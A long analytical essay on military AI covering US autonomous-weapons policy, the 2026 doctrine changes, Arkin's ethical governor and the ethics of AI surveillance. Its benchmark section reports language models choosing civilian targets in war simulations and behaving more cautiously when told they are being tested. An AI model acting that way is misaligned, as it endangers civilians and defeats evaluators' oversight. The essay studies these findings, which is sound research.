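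In the review before the armed forces field the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The reviewers now want evidence, including a demonstration that the controls and training work. Somebody must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and lawyers must have finished their review. If the armed forces later substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, the new version must go through both stages again.

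Many weapons are exempt. The table applies the directive's categories to some typical cases.

| Weapon and use | Why it is exempt or not | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a flotilla that an officer has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship, while an operator supervises | Local defence against equipment | No |
| The same gun protecting an uncrewed vessel on deployment | Defence of a deployed uncrewed vessel against equipment | No |
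| System that jams drones by itself without destroying them | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Supervised gun that selects and fires on people approaching a base | Its targets are people | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for any launcher of one type | Autonomous and used for attack | Yes |

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on "materiel", or equipment. The Pentagon and the ICRC thus both distinguish people from objects, but the ICRC would prohibit an autonomous gun that fires on people, while American policy requires senior officials to approve it.

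A commander in the field also has less freedom than the phrase "appropriate levels" might suggest. She needs specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, for example to set a ship's automatic missile defence to fire on people ashore. Before a weapon reaches her, officials in Washington have made most of the decisions about how much autonomy is acceptable. She is responsible for using it with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

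In urgent military need, any of the officials involved in the review may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it. The waiver provision contains no time limit and no requirement to inform the public. The law of war and the general standard on human judgment still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to follow the procedure for checking that a weapon meets that standard.

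### What is known about completed reviews

Very little about these reviews is public. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report. According to that report, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review in the policy's first seven years. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. A spokesperson gave DefenseScoop the same answer that September. Nothing more recent about a completed review appears to be public.

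There may have been little to review, because the autonomous weapons that American forces are known to use are mostly supervised missile defences, which are exempt from review. Officials may also have approved or rejected weapons in secret. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but it also found no direct Pentagon denial. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strictly the reviewers apply their tests, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

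### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved the unpublished targeting doctrine that Bloomberg later described. The doctrine covers how military staffs choose targets, whereas Directive 3000.09 governs the weapons that the department develops, fields and uses. The doctrine's new chapter on the future contains the passage about AI initiating actions while people monitor it. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, the chapter also contains a warning that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

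The doctrine does not order anyone to adopt such systems. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war whatever automated tool they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The change is still significant because official doctrine now treats having a human in the loop as current practice that future forces may abandon.

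Pentagon officials have described the current rules as stricter than they are. One told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Another said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", as reported in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The first statement may accurately describe what American forces do today. But the directive contains no such guarantee, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without an operator's further involvement.

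President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, and its main purpose is to make the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The update must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The memorandum does not mention the standard of appropriate human judgment, so it leaves open whether the Pentagon should keep that standard.

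Another passage requires the AI that agencies adopt to be "controllable". The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop could meet that definition, which doesn't require anyone to approve an attack beforehand.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. That fits the view that commanders answer for what they use. But the passage on commanders' accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not specify who answers for a mistaken strike. Other provisions concern companies that limit how the government uses their products.

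The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. A search in December found no revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have completed the update without publishing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best available guide to the policy. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text, told NOTUS that he was not very concerned about a rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the department would move too fast and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for details. The Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

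Meanwhile the Pentagon was reorganising itself to acquire many more drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each armed service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

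The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Creating a combatant command of this kind requires a law, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in the annual defence bill as doubtful. If Congress does not act, the memo's two signatories expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

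The word "autonomous" in the command's name doesn't mean that all its weapons will select their own targets. The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and a pilot can fly an unmanned drone by remote control. The mission statement does not mention human judgment. But if even a small share of the new drones select their own targets, the officials who run the senior review will have much more work than they seem to have had so far.

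Defence against drones already shows the pressure for speed. On 28 September Hegseth ordered legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be completed within ten days of the reviewers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The order doesn't change the rules on using these weapons. There is a good argument for it, because soldiers may die waiting for a defence that works. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that other services have already tested, but it would be very short for a new weapon that chooses among targets near civilians.

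### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's position is close to the American one. In a 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", this allows the amount of human involvement to vary with the circumstances. Unlike the United States, Britain says outright that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

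China sounded stricter in 2018, when it told the UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, that killed indiscriminately and that could evolve beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would not cover most of the disputed ones. A later Chinese paper distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

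Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Of the three, it gives governments the most discretion. The CSIS analysts say Russia is developing its V2U drone without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western forces observe, but they also judge that no army has yet fielded a drone that performs every step of a mission by itself.

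All three governments can therefore say they support human control, but they mean different things by it, and the term excludes few of the weapons their armed forces want.

### Command in place of control

One response is to replace the word "control," which suggests a person with a hand on the weapon during the attack, with "command," which suggests giving orders beforehand and being responsible for the result. A general commands units she cannot see, and she is still considered responsible for their actions even though she does not approve each shot.

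The Australian researcher Kate Devitt developed this idea in a 2023 chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to speak for themselves. Before an operation, commanders would draw up an "advance control directive" authorising what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow properly. This would let commanders think carefully in advance and would record who had authorised what.

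This would help with the responsibility gap, because investigators could compare what a weapon did with what a named officer had authorised. It would also give the officer a reason to think through bad outcomes before signing. The comparison with commanding soldiers is weaker, because a platoon that finds a school where its orders described a barracks can understand that the orders no longer fit and refuse to attack. A weapon will stop only if somebody foresaw the problem and built in a way to detect it.

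Another difficulty with the medical comparison is that the officer accepts risks on behalf of civilians who have no say, whereas a patient accepts risks to her own body. The case for meaningful human command is therefore most convincing where few civilians are present and conditions change little, which is also where the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons.

### Does "appropriate" rule anything out?

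Critics argue that an undefined standard cannot exclude anything. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns. Horowitz gave the critics some support when he told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The United States replies that the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2016 statement, its mission to the United Nations said that the right level of human judgment depends on where a weapon operates. If one definition had to cover both a drone over a city and a ship's missile defence, it would either permit too much over the city or stop the ship's defence from working. Defenders can add that "meaningful human control" is no more precise, a point also made in Just Security, and that armies apply proportionality without a formula.

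The reply refutes the claim that the policy excludes nothing. A weapon would fail the directive's tests if it could not be kept within an intended time and area and would neither stop nor request further input. It would also fail if trained operators could not understand its controls. These limits would exclude some of the weapons that worried Sparrow.

They would not necessarily catch the drone that hunts launchers over farmland and suburbs for two hours. The directive ties the area and duration to what the commander intends, without setting a maximum for either. If she intends a two-hour search of that area, and the reviewers are satisfied that the design accounts for the risk to residents, the drone could pass. The ICRC's proposal would rule it out because civilians live there.

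The comparison with proportionality is also imperfect. Courts and military investigators have applied that rule to known attacks, so commanders can learn something about its limits from past cases. Nobody outside the Pentagon can learn what "appropriate" means in this way, because the department does not discuss its reviews of individual weapons. It could publish how many weapons it has approved and rejected, and briefly explain why, while keeping technical details secret.

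Without such a record, the policy depends on officials following their own procedures, and some evidence suggests that they do not always follow related ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

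The survey does not show that anyone has broken Directive 3000.09. The ten projects included surveillance and decision-support tools as well as weapons, some were at an early stage, and the 2021 principles are guidance, which carries less force than a directive. But the directive also relies on monitoring after a weapon enters service, and on staff who understand the Pentagon's AI principles. The division that helps teach those principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

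## The case that autonomous weapons can reduce harm

Campaigners and the Pentagon both treat autonomy in weapons as a risk to be banned or managed. Some engineers and philosophers reply that refusing autonomy can also be wrong. They argue that a government needs a good reason to send soldiers if a machine would kill fewer civilians, or would keep the soldiers alive without endangering anyone else.

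### Arkin's argument from human failings

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, bases his case on how people behave in battle. Frightened soldiers shoot too early, exhausted ones misread what they see, and some who have just lost a friend take revenge on whoever is nearby. A robot feels no fear or anger and does not tire. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is clear, even if waiting gets it destroyed. Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, not ideal ones, so a robot could make mistakes and still be an improvement. According to Routledge's summary of his 2009 book, the first steps towards robots that outperform soldiers ethically are "within reach in the future".

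The most persuasive argument is that a robot can hold fire when a soldier can't safely do so. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family, and he could die if he waits. A robot could let the car come closer. But this works only if the army is willing to lose robots and has no soldiers just behind them. A fault in shared software could also affect every checkpoint that uses it, whereas one soldier's panic affects only his own.

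### Strawser's duty to protect soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended a different duty in his 2010 article *Moral Predators*. He argued that if you order someone to do something worthwhile, you must not expose that person to a lethal risk that a safer method would avoid, other things being equal. An officer should not send a sergeant to defuse a bomb if an available robot can do it. For the same reason, Strawser thought armies fighting a just war ought to use drones where they work as well as crewed aircraft. He saw drones as the latest step in a long history of moving soldiers farther from the enemy, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) explains.

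Strawser was writing about remotely piloted aircraft. Replacing a drone pilot in Nevada with software would not save the pilot's life, because the pilot is already out of range. Strawser's argument supports autonomy only where operators are in danger, such as when a crew has to work close to the front. He also co-wrote the 2015 objection that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons, so it would be a mistake to count him as a supporter.

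The duty holds only when other things are equal, so it does not settle the question if the safer method for soldiers is more dangerous for civilians. Some critics think this is already true of drones. Hall cites Jai Galliott, who argues that drone warfare violates the principle of proportionality, properly understood.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin also tried to show how a machine could obey the law. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe software that sits between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor was one of four designs in Arkin's book, according to Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*.

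The governor takes a proposed strike through these steps:

1. **Identification.** The sensors supply a label, such as "enemy convoy", and a certainty score. If the score is below the threshold for the mission, the weapon does not fire.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks every active prohibition, whether it comes from the law of war or from the rules of engagement for the mission. A single violation blocks the strike.
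3. **Obligations.** At least one instruction must require an attack on this kind of target. As Communications of the ACM notes, that obligation has to come from a human.
4. **Collateral damage.** The governor searches the available weapons and release points for the least harmful effective combination. It then compares the expected harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance.

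The strike goes ahead only if it passes every step. Otherwise the governor blocks it and reports the reason, so the drone or its commander can plan something else.

Arkin and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that found an enemy convoy inside its approved zone. There was a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The sensors had identified the convoy with enough certainty, attacking it broke no prohibition, and the drone's orders included the rule that "enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor therefore went on to assess collateral damage. It chose a guided bomb, which had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, over a missile with a 20 per cent chance. It then found a release point from which the bomb would damage neither the hospital nor the apartments. The governor approved the strike, although it might still kill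 the people in the taxi.

This answer depended on prior information that the vehicles belonged to the enemy, where the hospital was, how many civilians were nearby, how far the blast would reach and how much the convoy mattered. The governor applies rules to facts like these, and most of the difficulty in war lies in establishing them. Arkin and colleagues made up the weapon figures for the demonstration and acknowledge that accurate identification is a "major assumption" of the research. If the sensors labelled a column of refugees as a convoy with high confidence, the later checks could all work as designed and the bomb would still fall on the refugees. The procedure also forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered, but the sensors would first have to detect the surrender.

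### Can software compute proportionality?

The governor's last step requires a limit on civilian harm for each level of military importance. The prototype used these limits:

| Military importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Critics object that proportionality compares military advantage with civilian deaths, which have no common unit. The table does not solve this problem, because somebody had to decide that a target of importance 3 justifies medium damage. Arkin and colleagues describe the values as purely hypothetical. At the highest level, the table allows high collateral damage, although the law would still forbid excessive harm. The search for the least harmful bomb raises the same difficulty, because it must combine damaged buildings and dead people into one figure.

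Defenders of autonomy can reply that human commanders face the same problem, and that armies already use numerical thresholds to help with it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, cites research on two American examples. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for sending urban strikes up for approval was reportedly 35.

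The reply shows that people lack a common scale too. But the American thresholds determined only who had to consider a strike. Even when a strike fell below the threshold, an officer still had to judge whether ten deaths were excessive for that target, whereas Arkin's table determines the final judgment. An officer can notice that the table gives an absurd answer in an unusual case, or that a launcher matters less because it has fired its last missile. Software could recognise the launcher's reduced importance only if someone had designed it to do so.

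Software can therefore apply a scale that people have chosen, perhaps more consistently than tired officers would. It cannot show that the scale is right, so people still have to choose one for each operation and take responsibility for that choice.

### Language models in a simulated war

Arkin's governor checks actions against rules that people have written. Armed forces are now trying language models, which learn from large amounts of text, as decision-support systems for planning. Drinkall tested how three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, choose targets without such a governor.

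Each simulation had six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

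Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets as crossing a red line because they conflict with the rule of distinction. Strikes on dual-use targets counted as a grey zone because their legality depends on the circumstances. Drinkall also gave every civilian or dual-use strike a fixed casualty score, the average number of deaths in three real attacks. The score was 5 for a bridge, 86 for a refugee camp and 221 for a residential city.

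| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Average casualty score, turns 1–4 | Average casualty score, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries can take up to 252 actions in a run, so if every country used its full allowance, Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target about 1.4 per cent of the time. That is still alarming in a planning tool, especially because the strikes became more harmful as the crisis went on. The only statistically significant difference between models in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5, and the region made no significant difference.

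A simulation like this can show that models behave differently in the same situation and sometimes choose an unlawful target without being told to, but it cannot predict how many civilians would die in a real war. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. No human players took part, so the results do not show whether officers would have done better. The results also do not refute Arkin, because every target in the game had a correct label and a simple rule against attacking hospitals and refugee camps would have blocked those strikes, though real targets do not come with reliable labels.

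### Results on other tests and newer models

GPT-4o did far better on a test of its knowledge of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and GPT-4o tied for the best score, 95.4 per cent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes another experiment, in which GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent of openly unlawful requests. Yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's runs. A model can evidently know a rule and still break it when the unlawful action is one option among many in a long crisis.

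In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for battle plans in 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and measured how often the plans respected the applicable legal limits. Plans from two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, complied 92 per cent and 88.5 per cent of the time, respectively. Across all the models, disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total.

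Three small models that can run on a laptop complied only 31 to 38.5 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues compressed the weakest to save memory, its score fell to 7.5 per cent. These results matter for autonomous weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the software it carries.

The exact scores deserve some caution because the three models that judged the answers, using checklists from military lawyers, were also among the models tested. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.4.

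In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2's median escalation rose from 175 to 900 when the game had a deadline, on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. A machine that feels no fear may therefore still act differently under time pressure if it relies on a language model, which weakens one of Arkin's assumptions.

Models may also behave better when their input indicates that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war. Their average answer was 20.7 out of 100, but it dropped to 7.3 when the prompt began with a statement that this was a test of their alignment with human values. The experiment did not cover targeting, but a similar effect could make a weapon look safer in trials than it would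 be in combat.

### People and machines on the same task

Arkin compares machines with soldiers, so the best evidence would be a trial in which both judged the same scenes with the same information and time to decide. Researchers would need to count lawful targets missed as well as attacks on the wrong targets, because a weapon could avoid hitting civilians by never firing. They should also test soldiers with a decision-support system, since the combination might do better than either alone. Such a trial would help show whether a weapon meets Simpson and Müller's condition that civilians must face less risk than they would from an all-human force.

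The closest published figures concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video and satellite images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces part of a Bloomberg report about a 2020 exercise in which the software selected an old tank and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system alerted a rocket launcher. Bloomberg reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

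Those figures favour people, but they are several years old and concern tanks, which are much easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes. A single accuracy figure also does not show how many errors would have led to a wrongful attack. According to a July 2026 book review in Lawfare, Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Yet during one American raid, the software spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. If people and machines tend to make different mistakes, that supports using them together more than it supports removing the person.

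No published trial appears to have compared how often soldiers and autonomous weapons attack the wrong target under the same conditions. Journalists have reported error rates from recent wars, but without comparable rates for people. For a ship under attack by several missiles at once, the case for autonomy is strong even without such a trial, because the crew could not react fast enough. For strikes near civilians, Arkin's claim remains a prediction. Armed forces may have better data that they keep secret, but new evidence may become scarcer. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

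## What is owed to people under AI surveillance and analysis

Outsiders can sometimes count a weapon's errors, because hitting the wrong target leaves wreckage and often witnesses. But if an intelligence agency wrongly marks a woman as dangerous, she may notice only that her visa is late or that the airline will not print her boarding pass.

In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form the wrong way round and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the American no-fly list. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January, when she tried to board a flight. She sued a year later, and the government fought the case until 2014, when a judge ordered it to correct its records. AI played no part in the agent's mistake, but software can now mark thousands of people as suspicious in an afternoon, and any of them could end up in Ibrahim's position.

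An agency looking for unknown threats, unlike an attacker who has identified a military target, has to search through people it has no reason to suspect, and nearly all of them are innocent. It cannot warn them, because a real spy among them would then change phones. People who don't know about the surveillance have no practical way to object to it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups because they could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or certainly would.

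People under AI surveillance and analysis depend on others to protect their interests, such as the judge who authorises the collection or the analyst who doubts a match. When that protection must start depends on when the intrusion begins.

### When the intrusion begins

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in a 2005 newspaper article that machines cannot invade privacy by collecting and sifting messages, because "a computer is not a sentient being". In his view, the sifting protects privacy because it keeps people from reading most of the messages.

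The philosopher Kevin Macnish has defended a similar position. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning to find a stranger with it on her table. If she has not opened it, he has lost control of the diary for a while but has lost no privacy, because she has learned nothing about him. He still thinks collection by agencies can be wrong for other reasons, including the risk of abuse.

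This view suits agencies that collect far more than their staff can read. In its AI ethics paper, *Pioneering a New National Security* (2021), Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, presents AI as help for analysts facing a growing volume of data and promises fairness, transparency and accountability. If the software discards irrelevant messages, analysts will also see fewer messages from innocent people. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020), a study by Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva that GCHQ commissioned, records both that argument and the opposing view, that the intrusion is the same whether a machine or a person processes the data.

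Those who hold the opposing view point out that an agency that stores a person's messages has power over her because it can read them whenever it likes. A later government could search them for reasons nobody had in mind when they were collected. People may also change their behavior because they think someone could be watching. Jonathon Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found a sudden, statistically significant fall after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. The readers did not know whether an official had looked at their browsing, and probably none had.

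AI strengthens this case. In 2005 a filter mostly looked for names, numbers and keywords, but a language model can now read a couple's messages and report that the marriage is failing, that the husband owes money and that the wife has stopped going to the mosque. If an agency turns such findings into a score and uses it to select travellers for questioning, the software has affected their lives before any official has read their messages. Other people's curiosity is only one of the reasons people want privacy, although Posner was right that the computer feels none.

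It would still be a mistake to treat every automated scan as equivalent to a person reading the messages, because an agency would then get no credit for deleting irrelevant ones within seconds or for showing its analysts ten people's messages instead of ten thousand.

The European Court of Human Rights took a position between these views in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021). The case concerned GCHQ's bulk interception, in which the agency copied traffic from internet cables and searched it afterwards. The court divided the process into stages:

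1. The agency intercepts communications, together with data about who contacted whom, and keeps them for a time.
2. Computers apply "selectors", such as an email address, to the stored material.
3. Analysts examine what the selectors have picked out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them and perhaps shares them with others.

The right to privacy applies at every stage of surveillance, and the intrusion grows from one stage to the next. The court considered it fairly minor for an agency to intercept a message and discard it immediately. Storing the message is already an interference, and automatic processing increases the need for safeguards. That need is greatest at the end, when the agency analyses information about a particular person or an analyst reads that person's messages.

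The judges found that Britain's former system of bulk interception violated the right to privacy because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the warrants, warrant applications did not specify the categories of selector, and selectors linked to a particular individual did not need prior internal approval. They did not forbid bulk interception itself.

The court's approach fits AI better than either of the simpler views, but it needs adjusting. Its stages are designed for a process in which computers select messages and people then analyse them. A model that summarises someone's messages during selection is already doing part of the analysis, so the strongest safeguards may have to apply at that stage.

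### Just intelligence

Philosophers have adapted the ethics of war to spying, again making the justification depend on the harm. In *The Ethics of Intelligence* (2014), Ross Bellaby starts from the interests that spying can damage, including privacy, autonomy and physical safety. The more a method damages them, the stronger the reason for using it must be. An agency also needs a just cause, proper authority and the right intention. It must try milder methods before harsher ones, keep the harm proportionate to the gain, and distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else.

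Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and the political scientist Mark Phythian debate a similar set of principles in *Principled Spying* (2018). Omand's list includes a reasonable prospect of success, a condition that in war rules out sacrificing lives in a hopeless campaign. When applied to surveillance, it means that an agency has to ask whether a search is likely to succeed before it searches millions of people's data.

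Of Bellaby's requirements, discrimination, which means distinguishing targets from others, is the hardest for bulk searches to meet. A person becomes a legitimate target through her own actions, such as joining a plot, and most people whose data an agency scans have done nothing of the kind. Defenders can reply that the agency scans the data to find out who has, and that only the people it selects become targets. This reply holds only if most of the people the software selects are legitimate targets, which is usually not the case when the threat is rare.

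### Ten million people and a hundred threats

Suppose an agency scans data on 10 million people, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software detects 99 per cent of real threats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people. No real system is known to predict terrorism this accurately.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
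| Total | about 10,100 | about 9,989,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 1 per cent of the flags are right. The software wrongly flags only a small share of innocent people, but there are so many innocent people that these mistakes far outnumber the real threats. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the share of flags that are right depends on how common real threats are.

If an analyst spends 30 minutes on each flag, the review takes about 5,050 hours, or roughly a year's work for three analysts. Half an hour is enough to look through some records, but probably not to establish that a stranger is harmless. If the agency cut the time to three minutes per flag, the review would take about 505 hours, and the analysts would do little more than approve or reject the software's summary.

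Even careful reviewers would leave many innocent people under suspicion. If they judged 95 per cent of cases correctly, whether or not the person was dangerous, they would keep about 94 of the real threats and 500 innocent people under suspicion. Only about 16 per cent of that group would be dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the software's flag doesn't influence the reviewers, which automation bias makes unlikely.

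The scan does help the agency, because a flagged person has about a 1 in 100 chance of being a threat, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a person picked at random. A flag can therefore justify a brief look at records the agency already lawfully holds, but not an arrest, a travel ban or a month of listening to someone's calls, because about 99 in 100 flagged people are innocent.

The example also affects what an overseer should ask for. The software's maker could truthfully advertise that it classifies 99.9 per cent of people correctly, but an overseer would learn almost nothing about the flags from that figure. She needs to know how many people the software flagged, how many flags were right, what the agency did to the wrongly flagged people before clearing them, and whether it then deleted their files. She also needs a random sample of people the software did not flag, because otherwise nobody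 will learn how many threats it misses.

Agencies can improve the result by searching a smaller group. Suppose investigators begin with 10,000 people connected to a known extremist network, 50 of whom are planning violence. The same software would correctly flag about 50 people and wrongly flag about 10. This is the best practical argument for starting from a suspicion, although doing so will not help find an attacker who has no known connections.

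In September 2026 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Nobody has published error rates for the system. If it were as accurate as the software in the example and one person in a hundred were committing fraud, about 91 per cent of its flags would be right. If it were looking for ten violent people among the million, about 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A single accuracy figure for both tasks would therefore mislead people about at least one of them.

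### The analyst's duty to show the grounds

The person a report describes usually cannot correct it, and the minister who reads it has no time to check it, so the analyst may be the last person able to compare a claim with its source. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for analysis across American intelligence agencies, already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and distinguish what the intelligence shows from what they have inferred or assumed. It also assigns numerical ranges to terms such as "likely", which means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent.

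Language models can undermine each of these requirements. A model may cite a plausible report number for a report that does not exist. This is the easiest error to catch, because the analyst can look up the number. A citation to a real report that doesn't support the sentence is harder to notice. The analyst has to open the report and read the passage, which uses up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

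Other claims have no traceable source, because a model can state something it learned in training without being able to show where it came from. It may also find the same claim in four reports and present it as well supported, when all four go back to one informant. An experienced analyst would ask how each source knew. Software could help check this, but only if the records it searches preserve where each report got its information.

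Uncertainty can disappear in a summary. Suppose an informant of unknown reliability has heard that a militia "may" move weapons through a village. If one summary leaves out the informant and the next leaves out "may", the reader sees only that the militia is moving weapons through the village. People made this kind of error long before language models. In 2002 American intelligence agencies published a shortened version of their estimate of Iraq's weapons, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later found that they had left out caveats in the classified text, such as "we judge". AI could repeat this error in thousands of routine reports that no committee will examine.

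The software is still worth using because it can read every report in an archive, including the ones that contradict the analyst's theory, and a second program can check her draft for missing caveats. She can make these uses fairly safe by writing the judgment herself and checking each cited passage. If the model drafts the judgment and she only edits the prose, she may have no reasons of her own to give for it.

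Someone who later investigates a mistake also needs to know what the analyst asked the model and what it answered. Writing about the American government as a whole, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that create no records of how they use AI effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. For an intelligence report, a useful record would contain the prompt, the model version, the documents the model used, the model's draft and the analyst's changes. But such a record would also preserve personal details about innocent people, so the agency has reason to limit who can open it and how long it is kept.

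### American rules before June 2026

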